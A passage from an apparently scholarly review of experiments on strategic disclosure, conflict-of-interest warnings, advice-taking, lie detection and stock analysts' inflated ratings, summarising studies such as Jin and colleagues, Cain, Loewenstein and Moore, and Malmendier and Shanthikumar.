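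Selection neglect is a closely related mistake in which people draw conclusions from the evidence they see as if nobody had selected it. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a laboratory study of disclosure by senders with more than one fact to report, gives the example of a firm that sells in Boston and New York but shows investors only its New York results. An investor who assumes that Boston is doing equally well makes this mistake.

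Benjamin Enke studied this mistake in 2020, using experiments in which people estimated an average from a selected sample. A substantial fraction just averaged the numbers they saw. His further tests suggested that many of them never thought of the missing numbers.

Receivers in Jin and colleagues' game had some protection against misreading silence. The blank screen reminded them that the sender had a number and had decided not to show it. When asked, they also knew that senders hid low numbers more often than high ones. Most products have no blank space where the missing fact should be, so people might misread silence more in ordinary life than in this experiment.

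### Feedback, roles and stakes

Feedback eventually removed almost all of the average error. The table shows how much receivers overestimated withheld numbers as the game went on.

| Rounds | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 16–30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 31–45 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

After guessing too high, receivers with feedback lowered their next guess after silence by about 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 in the fixed-role group. Some of any such drop is due to chance, because an unusually high guess tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. But Jin and colleagues still found a difference between the two groups when they looked only at people whose previous guess had been moderate.

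Senders responded to receivers' growing suspicion by reporting more often. In the last five rounds with feedback, they reported two thirds of their 2s and all of their 3s. The unraveling argument predicts this shift, but it took 40 rounds of feedback to get this far. In the last 15 rounds, receivers still lost about 6 percent of the best attainable payoff. Their average guess was almost exactly right by then, but individuals still guessed too high or too low.

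Everyone who received feedback also changed roles. Changing roles without feedback made little difference to guesses after silence, so the feedback probably caused most of the change in those guesses. The experiment can't show whether people who are always receivers, as most consumers are, would learn equally fast.

Statistics about other people's behaviour were much less useful than personal experience. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed the participants whose roles changed how many times senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. Participants could calculate the average withheld number exactly from these counts. They then played five more rounds. Among those who had previously had no feedback, the average guess after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17, while the true average was about 1.6. Among those who had received feedback all along, the average guess rose from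 1.43 to 1.61. Neither change was statistically significant.

This makes it less likely that a public record of past behaviour would teach receivers quickly. In the 2001 cheap-talk experiment by Blume and co-authors, receivers who saw summaries of everyone's play did become less gullible, but they saw the summaries repeatedly and over many more rounds. A single table may not be enough, or people may not see how to use it.

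Higher stakes didn't help receivers either. Participants in the fixed-role group made one more decision for ten times the usual pay, against a computer that copied a real opponent's past choice. For receivers, a perfect guess was worth $4.40 instead of 44 cents. They lost 9.3 percent of the best attainable payoff, compared with 10.5 percent before, a difference that could easily be chance. Senders' losses fell from 5.5 to 3.4 percent. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain receivers' mistakes very well, although $4.40 is a small sum and each receiver made only one such guess.

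### Markets in which silence did unravel

Some earlier experiments produced results much closer to the theory. In Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey's 1989 study, sellers decided whether to disclose an asset's quality before several buyers bid for it at auction. Jin and colleagues report that both the quality of the undisclosed assets and the prices buyers paid for them unraveled. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999) compared verifiable disclosure with cheap talk in a market where sellers knew more than buyers. Sellers' reports converged to the unraveling prediction when disclosure was verifiable. Fréchette and colleagues recount that cheap talk led to more trade than theory predicts, partly because buyers were too credulous.

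These experiments don't establish that markets make buyers less naive, because they differ from Jin and colleagues' game in several ways at once. Buyers in the 1989 auctions competed with one another, and they bid a price instead of guessing a number. Jin and colleagues point out that auctions leave room for other biases. For example, if the winner pays his own bid, buyers have a reason to bid less than they think an asset is worth. A low price for an undisclosed asset then doesn't prove that buyers understood why the seller was silent. An auction could also have the opposite effect and give naive buyers more influence over the price, because the highest bidder is often the most optimistic.

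Repetition is a more likely explanation. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) notes that full unraveling appeared in the earlier auction experiments after enough rounds. This agrees with what Jin and colleagues found in the group that received feedback.

Perfect receivers wouldn't guarantee full disclosure. In a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, workers could disclose their productivity to an employer played by a computer, which left no room for naive receivers. Unraveling was still incomplete, which Deversi and colleagues attribute to the senders' limited reasoning. A worker of middling productivity has to foresee that better workers will disclose and that this will make silence look worse.

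### Vague and partial disclosure

Senders who cannot lie may still be able to be vague. A college that ranks tenth can call itself a "top 10" college, which is true but suggests a higher rank. Deversi and colleagues compared two games in which each sender had a number from 0 to 5. Senders could disclose either the exact number or nothing in one game, and any range containing the number in the other.

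If every receiver were rational, the permitted wording wouldn't matter. A receiver who heard "2 to 5" would conclude that the number was 2, because a sender with a 3 would have said "3 to 5". Deversi and colleagues assume instead that some receivers are fully naive and take the middle of the range, which is 3.5 for "2 to 5". A sender's best message is then always the range from the true number up to 5. Sophisticated receivers can work out the exact number, while naive receivers overestimate every number except 5.

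If senders must be exact, those with low numbers say nothing. Suppose half of receivers are naive. In the model's equilibrium, senders with a 0 or a 1 stay silent. Naive receivers then guess 2.5, the average of all numbers, and sophisticated receivers guess 0.5. The model implies these average squared errors:

| Receivers | Senders may give a range | Senders must be exact or silent |
|---|---|---|
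| Naive | 2.29 | 1.42 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0.08 |
| All | 1.15 | 0.75 |

The rule requiring precision therefore makes senders stay silent more often but reduces error. Naive receivers gain much more than sophisticated ones lose. Deversi and colleagues prove that average accuracy is higher under this rule whatever the share of naive receivers.

Participants behaved much as the model predicts. In the flexible game, the most common message was close to the predicted range, and senders disclosed more often than in the precise game, where they had to be exact. Receivers fell into two distinct groups, naive and sophisticated, and the naive receivers made smaller mistakes in the precise game.

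The evidence that precision improves accuracy overall is weaker. The difference in accuracy was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, because a few senders in the precise game failed to disclose a 5. It became significant when Deversi and colleagues considered only senders who chose rationally. They argue that such senders best represent firms, which is reasonable, but the result depends on excluding the other senders. Receivers saw their earnings after each of the 15 rounds and became more sophisticated over time.

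Li and Schipper (2020) gave senders even more freedom, letting them disclose any set of numbers that included the true one. According to Deversi and colleagues, the results indicate a high average level of step-by-step reasoning by both senders and receivers. But Jin and colleagues note that Li and Schipper's participants had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of possible numbers to a set of a different size. If learning is this specific, a shopper who has learned to distrust silence about one product might not distrust silence about another.

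Silence is also harder to interpret when senders don't all want to look better than they are. Suppose a sender with a 1 wants to pass for a 2, a sender with a 2 for a 3, and a sender with a 3 for a 1. These motives run in a circle, so the receiver has no obvious worst case to assume. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018), in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, varied whether senders' motives were circular. According to Deversi and colleagues' summary, receivers did better when they were not. Senders who wanted to pass for someone else were also more likely to stay silent or disclose only part of the truth.

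A receiver can often check some of a sender's claims but not others. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) gave each sender two scores from 1 to 9, which might represent a job candidate's skills. The receiver wanted to accept senders whose scores added up to at least 11, but every sender wanted to be accepted. The sender made a claim about both scores, and the receiver then saw one true score. The sender chose which score to reveal in one version, and the receiver chose in the other.

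If senders always show their better score, a receiver who accepts anyone showing at least a 7 makes the wrong decision for 15 of the 81 possible pairs of scores, compared with 36 for a receiver who rejects everybody. In theory, a receiver can't do better than 15 wrong decisions, even by committing to a rule in advance.

Senders who could choose which score to reveal typically revealed the better one and exaggerated the other. Receivers responded sensibly on average but inconsistently, and earned less than the theoretical best. Letting receivers choose which score to check did not significantly change their earnings. They chose erratically, so they were less likely to see the sender's better score than when senders chose.

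### Senders who announce a plan

In all these games, the sender decides what to reveal after learning the truth. Fréchette and colleagues studied senders who could commit to a plan beforehand. In their experiment, 384 New York University students played 25 rounds of a game with an urn containing two blue balls and one red ball. The receiver won $2 for correctly guessing the colour of the ball drawn, and the sender won $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

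The sender announced how often they would send each message for each colour, and the receiver saw this plan. After the draw, the sender could secretly revise it. The message followed the announced plan with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, and otherwise it followed the revision. Both players knew this probability. In half of the sessions, senders could say "red", "blue" or nothing, whatever the colour. In the other half, they had to tell the truth or say nothing.

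Commitment reverses the meaning of silence, making it evidence that the ball is red. If the announced plan always applies and senders cannot lie, the sender's best plan is to stay silent about every red ball and reveal half of the blue ones. Of six draws, on average two are red and four are blue, so the sender stays silent about two red balls and two blue ones. Silence therefore raises the chance of red from one third to one half. A receiver who hears nothing is then indifferent between guessing red and blue, and guesses red if ties go to the sender, who wins four times in six.

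Fréchette and colleagues used the correlation between the ball's colour and the receiver's guess to measure how much information reached receivers. The table gives preliminary results from a 2017 presentation. The third column shows what the correlation would have been if receivers had reasoned perfectly about the plans senders actually chose.

| Rule, and chance that the announced plan applies | Equilibrium | With perfect receivers | Actual |
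|---|---|---|---|
| Truth or silence, 20% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Truth or silence, 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Truth or silence, 100% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Free to lie, 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Free to lie, 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Free to lie, 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

As theory predicts, stronger commitment made communication less informative when senders could not lie, and more informative when they could. But the ban on lying mattered much more than predicted. When the plan always applies, the correlation should be 0.50 under both rules, because a sender who may lie can do equally well by saying "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. The actual correlation was 0.67 when senders could not lie and 0.21 when they could.

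Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to *commitment blindness*, meaning that some senders planned as if they could not commit. In preliminary data for the truth-or-silence game with full commitment, about half of the plans resembled the best one. Another third revealed nearly every red ball and hid most of the blue ones, as in an ordinary disclosure game. The remaining plans revealed almost everything. Senders who were slow to see how silence could help them gave receivers more information than theory predicts.

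Receivers took into account whether senders could lie. When the announced plan applied only 20 percent of the time, they guessed red after 97 percent of "red" messages if senders could not lie, and after 37 percent if they could. Even 37 percent was too high, because a perfect receiver facing the senders who could lie would hardly ever have guessed red.

Receivers also gave too much weight to the literal meaning of a message. Fréchette and colleagues compared "red" and "blue" messages that implied the same chance of a red ball under the sender's announced plan. When senders could lie, receivers were 11 to 18 percentage points less likely to guess red after "blue" than after "red". The difference was 15 points even with full commitment, when receivers could see exactly how the sender had produced the message. At least part of their error therefore came from failing to work out what a known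 plan implied, rather than from misjudging the sender's behaviour.

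## Experiments on biased advice and on detecting lies

In most of the games so far, the receiver knew from the rules what the sender wanted. A patient or a home buyer often doesn't know this, and the usual remedy is to make advisers declare their conflicts of interest. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, notes that medical societies ask this of doctors and business channels ask it of stock analysts. A declaration reveals the sender's motive but not the state, so the receiver still has to work out how far the motive has distorted the advice.

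### Coins in a jar

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in an article also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the remedy on 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Estimators saw six jars of coins, each for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed how much each held. The amounts ranged from $10.01 to $27.06. Advisers examined the jars up close, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators written suggestions.

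An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, less for a larger error and nothing for an error above $5. Some advisers earned money on the same schedule. The others had a conflict of interest: their pay rose with the amount by which the estimator guessed too high, and reached its maximum of $5.50 once the guess was more than $5 over. In one of the two conflict groups, a note in large bold type told the estimator that the adviser's pay depended on a high guess. The dissertation gives these averages:

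| | Same interests, disclosed | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

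The private estimates show that advisers knew they were exaggerating. After writing their advice, they could earn up to $2 for an accurate private estimate. The gap between the advice and this estimate was $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and $7.10 when it was disclosed.

Estimators reacted to the warning, but not enough. Compared with the group whose advisers had the same interests, they received advice that was $7.68 higher and subtracted about $3.75 more from it. This corrected for roughly half of the difference and left their guesses $3.93 higher. If the advisers' bias is taken to be $5, the point at which their pay stopped rising, almost four fifths of that bias reached the estimators' guesses. In Cai and Wang's game, about a sixth did. One likely reason is that Cai and Wang's receivers knew the sender's exact payoffs, while these estimators knew only the direction of the bias.

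However, nearly everyone underestimated the coins. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The average guess was almost exactly right among estimators with a disclosed conflict, and $4 too low among those with honest advisers. The disclosed group's larger errors came from more widely scattered guesses, as in Cai and Wang's game. Cain also scored the guesses against the average private estimate of advisers who had no conflict. By that measure, the average error was $3.41 with honest advisers, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

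The loss of earnings is also less certain than accounts of this experiment usually suggest. The fall from $1.59 to $1.25 narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance, although it is significant when earnings are recalculated from the advisers' estimates. The evidence that disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more is stronger.

### House prices

The follow-up removed most of these problems. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) describes four studies of why disclosure backfires, and the dissertation reports the one on house prices in detail. In that study, 261 people either estimated the sale prices of four houses near the Carnegie Mellon campus or advised the estimators. Estimators had a photograph, a map and a description of each house, so they could form their own view. Advisers also had the tax assessment and the prices of comparable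 homes. Each estimator had the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict copied out the statement by hand.

| | Same interests, disclosed | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $3,840 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Estimator's guess | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
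| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

The houses sold for about $190,400 on average, so in this study subtracting more from inflated advice brought estimators closer to the truth. Disclosure made them subtract about $14,000 more, but it also raised the advice by about $19,000, and estimators' earnings fell by more than a third, a statistically significant drop. Advisers' pay stopped rising once the estimator's guess was $50,000 too high. The conflict raised guesses by about a third of that $50,000 when it was hidden and by about half when it was disclosed, compared with the group in which advisers and estimators had the same interests. The difference between a third and a half could be due to chance.

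Estimators learned the true price of the previous house before each of the last two rounds, and this didn't noticeably help them. Two rounds is very little practice, though Cain points out that most home buyers never get any. They seldom find out what the houses they turned down sold for.

In both studies, disclosure changed the behaviour of advisers and estimators at the same time. Cain and Moore ran a simpler experiment that tested only the receivers. They asked 112 students factual questions, including one about the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or 50 percent too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high. Others read that the source wanted them to answer too low, that the suggestion was random, or that its source might have some unspecified motive. The suggestions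 pulled the answers strongly towards them, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. This effect, which psychologists call *anchoring*, is one reason why people under-correct even when they know which way to adjust.

### Why a warning makes advisers worse

Cain and colleagues propose two explanations for the extra exaggeration. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice may raise it to compensate, which they call *strategic exaggeration*. Or the adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call *moral licensing*.

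The model of a market with some credulous investors predicts the strategic kind. In that model, if disclosure makes some credulous receivers sophisticated, inflation and the average squared error rise, but the average error doesn't. The coin and house experiments had somewhat similar results. Inflation rose sharply, the average guess rose by an amount that could be due to chance, and estimators earned less. But the match is loose, because the advisers in these experiments lost nothing if the estimator guessed too high.

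A later experiment fits moral licensing better. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, told advisers exactly how many of the 900 dots on a grid were filled in. Their advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the true number, 409. The adviser earned $5 if the advisee's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

When the conflict was hidden, the advice was 29 dots too high on average and the estimates were 14 too high. When it was disclosed, the advice was 92 too high and the estimates were 100 too high. Advisees said that they trusted disclosed advisers less, yet their average estimate was no lower than the advice. The estimates varied enormously, so a few very high guesses may have pulled up that average. Still, strategic exaggeration alone shouldn't raise the average error of the estimates, which rose about sevenfold.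 Only a third of advisers with a hidden conflict gave advice so high that following it would earn the advisee nothing, compared with two thirds of those who had to disclose. Many people seem to hold back from misleading someone who is unaware of their motive, and disclosure seems to remove this restraint.

Two of the 2011 studies looked for the mechanisms directly. According to the summary in *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), many of the advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group gave more moderate advice because they feared the advisee would dismiss anything extreme. The evidence was stronger for moral licensing, as participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone if a disclosure came first.

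### Following advice one doesn't believe

An adviser can influence people's choices without changing their beliefs. In Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), many advisees followed advice they could see was bad.

The researchers parked a mobile laboratory in Pittsburgh and offered passers-by a roll of one of two dice, each with its own list of prizes. In a pilot, 98 percent of people preferred die A. Advisers with a conflict of interest could win a prize only if the advisee chose die B, and most recommended die B. The advisee read the full list of prizes and then chose while the adviser watched.

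| Advisees told to choose the worse die | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed by the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 53% chose it | 81% chose it |
| Experiment 2, with prizes worth more | 36% chose it | 82% chose it |

Advisees who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues compare this to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. People may give when asked directly, though they would rather not have been asked. A disclosure such as "I get a prize if you choose B" can sound like a warning or a request.

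The third experiment separated the two meanings. Every advisee learned of the conflict, either from the adviser or from a private note by the experimenters. Among advisees who were advised to choose the worse die, 84 percent chose it if they heard of the conflict from the adviser, but only 52 percent did if they read the note. Trust was about the same in both groups. Compliance also fell in later experiments when advisees could decide in private or change their minds afterwards.

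These advisees made a costly choice without holding a false belief, so they didn't under-correct for the bias. A researcher who recorded only their choices would have counted them as credulous. The effect probably depends on a person being present, which limits what it implies for impersonal notices such as "Sponsored" labels on AI recommendations. The largest prize was also only a $50 voucher, and people might be less obliging when their savings or health are at stake.

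### Advisers who can refuse a conflict

Sah and Loewenstein repeated the dot experiment but let advisers choose whether to be paid $5 for an accurate estimate or $10 for one that was at least 100 dots too high.

Among members of the Pittsburgh public, 63 percent accepted the conflict of interest when advisees wouldn't learn of it, and 33 percent accepted it when they would. Among alumni of a university in the northeastern United States, the shares were 39 and 16 percent. Most who refused gave ethical reasons, though some thought an honest adviser would be more persuasive. In the Pittsburgh group, advisers who refused earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted.

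Advisees benefited because fewer advisers had a motive to mislead them. The share of advisees who came within 10 dots of the truth rose from 14 to 35 percent in the first group and from 30 to 51 percent in the second. Disclosure deterred advisers who minded looking biased from accepting the conflict, but the alumni who accepted it exaggerated by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose it.

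A third group of alumni could also choose whether to disclose their decision about the conflict. If they didn't, the advisee received a notice saying so. About 24 percent accepted the conflict, not significantly more than under mandatory disclosure. All 65 advisers who refused it disclosed that they had, as the unraveling argument predicts. Of the 20 who accepted it, 11 disclosed that. Advisees had less trust in advisers who didn't disclose. The notice may have mattered, like the blank screen in Jin and colleagues' game.

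### Feedback, sanctions and obvious lies

Other researchers have challenged the claim that disclosure backfires even when advisers can't avoid the conflict. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) points out that advisers in the coin-jar experiment faced no penalty for dishonesty, so widespread bias was to be expected.

Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the original result but found that it shrank or even reversed as participants gained experience. Their earlier working paper, *Disclosing conflict of interest* (2006), suggests that the harm from disclosure may come from using inexperienced participants and may matter less among experienced auditors. It also reports that disclosure interfered with reputation building, so experience did not remove every harm.

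In Church and Kuang's *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), an investor could put money into a risky asset, which doubled the money if the investor's forecast was close to the true value and halved it otherwise. The adviser earned more from a higher forecast, but only if the investor invested, so the investor could deny the adviser that gain by not investing. In some sessions, the investor could also pay to have the adviser punished for bad advice.

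Advisers exaggerated much less when they faced both disclosure and sanctions, and investors' forecasts became more accurate. Sanctions should have had no effect if investors were purely selfish, because punishing an adviser cost money and brought no compensation, and the pair never met again. Disclosure alone didn't make the advice worse, but it didn't improve it enough either. Church and Kuang argue that disclosure and sanctions work together because an investor who doesn't know about the conflict has no reason to pay for punishment.

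Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these designs make dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range that was certain to contain the true value, so feedback could expose any suggestion outside it as a lie. Church and Kuang's sanctions always hit an adviser who had given bad advice, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Cain and Banker make a similar objection to Sah's 2019 study, which found that disclosure reduced bias in medical settings, where professional norms put patients first. Some of the study's medical advisers knew they were recommending the worse option, while its financial advisers could plausibly claim to believe in their recommendations.

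Some researchers argue that a doctor with ties to a drug company usually believes the prescription is right for the patient. The patient may never learn whether another drug would have worked better, and even the doctor may not know that the company's payments influenced the choice.

This is a good reason not to expect the laboratory remedies to work in a clinic, but it applies to the pessimistic experiments as well. The coin-jar advisers wrote down private estimates about $7 below their advice, so they were aware of most of their bias. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers knew the exact number of dots and could not have been honestly mistaken, yet disclosure backfired there too. Their advisees, though, received no feedback and could not punish anyone. Disclosure seems to work because the receiver can discover a lie and do something about it, whether or not the adviser is consciously lying.

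A second opinion can help even if nobody discovers the truth. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of conflicted advice more or less at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed, but gave it less weight when they also heard from an unbiased adviser. They did so only if they heard both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased.

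### Trust as a default

Estimators who take advice at face value may seem gullible. Psychologists who study lying have found some evidence that people are gullible, although participants in their experiments usually learn much less about the sender's motive than the estimators do.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which about 24,000 people judged whether others were lying, without special aids such as polygraphs. They were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. They correctly judged 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies.

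In his *truth-default theory* (2014), Timothy Levine proposes that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it is a lie. They start to wonder when something prompts them to, such as an apparent motive to deceive, a contradiction, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. Levine argues that believing by default is usually sensible, because most people are honest most of the time. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), 60 percent reported telling no lies in the previous 24 hours, and about 5 percent of respondents told nearly half of all lies.

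Bond and DePaulo's averages show why suspicion often makes people less accurate. Suppose that 10 of every 100 statements are lies. A typical judge would correctly identify about 5 of them, but would also call 35 of the 90 true statements lies, so about seven in eight accusations would be false. The judge would be right about 60 percent of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90 percent of the time. This calculation assumes, contrary to the theory, that judges remain equally suspicious however rare lies are, but it still shows how little judges can learn from a speaker's manner.

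Believing everyone is less accurate when senders have a known reason to lie. If 70 of every 100 conflicted advisers exaggerate, it is right only 30 percent of the time. Disclosing a conflict should prompt people to stop assuming honesty, and advisees in the experiments did report less trust. But even a suspicious advisee must decide how much to discount the advice, which judging a statement as "lie" or "truth" doesn't require. Most lie-detection studies also showed judges brief statements by strangers and gave them no way to check the facts, so they tested the reading of faces and voices more than correction for motives.

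### The case against gullibility

Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. These assess whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits with what the listener already believes. Part of their argument is evolutionary. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until they no longer benefited from listening, and they would stop. Since human communication has lasted, listeners must benefit from it on average.

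The argument shows that people can't be helplessly credulous overall, but it doesn't show that they discount a particular adviser's claim by the right amount. For example, a home buyer who gains a lot from honest advisers and loses a little to each biased one is still better off listening.

Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's co-authors, developed the case in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He contends that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns persuade far fewer people than their reputation suggests, and work best when their message matches what people already think. Some of the best evidence on campaigns comes from Kalla and Broockman (2018), who combined 49 field experiments and estimated that contact with a campaign had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections.

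Voters in a general election already know a lot about the parties and hear from both sides. Someone guessing the value of a jar of coins has little information with which to check an adviser's estimate. Voters' resistance to campaigns is therefore weak evidence that people will resist an adviser who knows more than they do and faces no competitor.

Experiments on advice without a conflict of interest are a closer comparison, and they also find resistance. Participants first make an estimate, then receive someone else's and finally make a revised one. The *weight on advice* is the share of the distance they move:

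(revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If two people are equally well informed and make independent errors, each should usually move halfway toward the other's estimate. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people gave much more weight to their own opinions than to advice, and other experiments typically put the average weight on advice at around a third. *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) showed that such an average can result from people often keeping their first estimate unchanged and at other times moving close to the midpoint.

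People are similarly reluctant to believe news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting False News and Doubting True News*, combined 67 papers in which about 194,000 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of headlines. Participants distinguished true from false news well, rating true items as more accurate than false ones by 1.12 standard deviations on average. They were also better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by about 0.32 standard deviations, whereas Bond and DePaulo's judges erred towards belief.

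The tasks differ because readers can compare a headline with what they know, while someone hearing a stranger's account of an event may have only the account itself to go on. Researchers also chose the headlines and asked participants to think about accuracy, which people browsing the news may not do. Participants judged whether each item was true, not how far a particular source had slanted it.

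### Stubborn but still misled

These findings are easier to reconcile if people decide separately how much weight to give an adviser and how much to correct for the adviser's motive. A person can give the adviser too little weight and still correct too little for the motive.

Suppose an estimator guesses that a jar holds $15 and an equally reliable adviser thinks it holds $17. The best combined estimate is then $16. An honest adviser says "$17" and a conflicted one says "$24".

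| Estimator | After "$17" from the honest adviser | After "$24" from the conflicted adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Moves halfway, subtracts all of the inflation | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| Moves a third of the way, subtracts half of it | $15.67 | $16.83 |
| Moves a third of the way, subtracts nothing | $15.67 | $18.00 |

The estimator in the bottom row follows the same rule in both kinds of experiment, but looks stubborn when the advice is ordinary and gullible when the adviser has a conflict of interest. Giving advice little weight limits the damage, since only a third of the inflation reaches the estimate, but it also discards part of what the honest adviser knows. Like the fixed discount in the analyst's market, it also fails against a sender who expects it.

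When people hear the advice may matter too. In the typical experiment on ordinary advice, people commit to an estimate before they hear the adviser's, and may then anchor on their own. In the house-price study, estimators saw the adviser's figure before they looked at the information about the house. This difference could partly explain why people seem stubborn in some experiments and credulous in others. It also suggests that writing down an estimate first would be an easy precaution for anyone consulting a biased adviser. The coin and house experiments can't show how well this would work, because nobody recorded what the estimators would have guessed without advice.

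## Evidence from markets

Investors can lose their savings by trusting a biased adviser, while participants in the advice experiments could lose a few dollars. Investors also have years to notice how their advisers' tips turn out. If high stakes and experience were enough to prevent under-correction, it should be rare in the stock market.

Markets are harder to interpret than laboratory games because nobody records what buyers believe. A buyer who overpays when a seller stays silent may be credulous, may not have noticed the silence, or may not have known that the seller had anything to disclose.

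### Stock analysts

Analysts at brokerage firms rate shares on a scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and they have several reasons to be generous. A "sell" brings in less trading than a "buy" because it is useful mainly to people who already own the share. Company managers may also stop talking to analysts who criticise them. The pressure is greatest on *affiliated* analysts, whose bank has helped the company sell its shares to the public.

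Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, examined whether investors allow for analysts' incentives. These figures come from their 2004 working paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*. Of about 121,000 recommendations issued between 1993 and 2002, fewer than 5 percent were "sell" or "strong sell". On a five-point scale, the average rating was 4.01 from affiliated analysts and 3.76 from unaffiliated ones.

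The researchers attributed trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions. For the two trading days around each recommendation, they compared the number of trades initiated by buyers with the number initiated by sellers. The table shows how many standard deviations this balance was from the share's norm for that year. Positive numbers mean more buying than usual, relative to selling.

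| Recommendation | Large traders, unaffiliated analyst | Large traders, affiliated analyst | Small traders, unaffiliated analyst | Small traders, affiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | +0.11 | −0.02 | +0.24 | +0.22 |
| Buy | +0.01 | −0.06 | +0.13 | +0.15 |
| Hold | −0.09 | −0.09 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Large traders acted as if every rating were one step too high. They sold after a "hold", did nothing unusual after a "buy" and bought only after a "strong buy" from an unaffiliated analyst. Small traders took the ratings literally and made no significant distinction between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts.

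The table shows that large traders discounted the ratings, but not that they discounted them by the right amount, so Malmendier and Shanthikumar overstate the result a little when they call the large traders' behaviour fully rational.

The cost to small traders is also uncertain. Over one year, a portfolio that followed affiliated analysts' recommendations literally did 17.8 percent worse than its past relationship with the market predicted, compared with 4.5 percent worse for unaffiliated analysts. But the gap was much smaller among companies that had recently issued shares, where the portfolios returned 11.5 and 13.8 percent respectively. In a more direct comparison, small traders earned 4 to 5 percentage points a year less than large traders on each dollar they traded after a recommendation.

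### Naivety or lack of information?

Comparing two groups who receive the same message from an analyst is a good way to isolate the receiver's error, because the analyst's motives are the same for both, though the groups may still differ in what they know.

Small traders may not have known which analysts were affiliated, because finding out which bank sold a company's shares takes some effort. Malmendier and Shanthikumar reply that this can't explain why small traders failed to discount ratings in general, since the scarcity of "sell" ratings should have made anyone suspicious. This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who hears about one share at a time may never see how analysts rate the others.

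A better test uses the 105 brokerage firms, out of 382, that never helped companies issue securities. Investors could identify these firms fairly easily, and the firms' ratings were less inflated. Buying the shares they recommended and holding them for a year led to an abnormal loss of 0.2 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for affiliated analysts. Small traders who understood the conflict but had little time for research could have followed these firms. Instead, small traders reacted less to these firms' "buy" and "strong buy" ratings than to those of other firms, although the differences were marginally significant.

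The data fit two other explanations poorly. Large traders' trading peaked on the day of the recommendation, so it is unlikely that they seemed unenthusiastic because they had heard the news early and already bought. The pattern was also much the same among analysts whom *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked as the best, so it probably did not arise because small traders were following worse analysts.

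These results cover only investors who act on recommendations. People who distrust analysts and ignore them don't contribute to the unusual buying, so the table doesn't show that most individual investors are naive. The error could also have no visible effect on share prices, because large traders' net buying was about 20 times small traders' in dollar terms.

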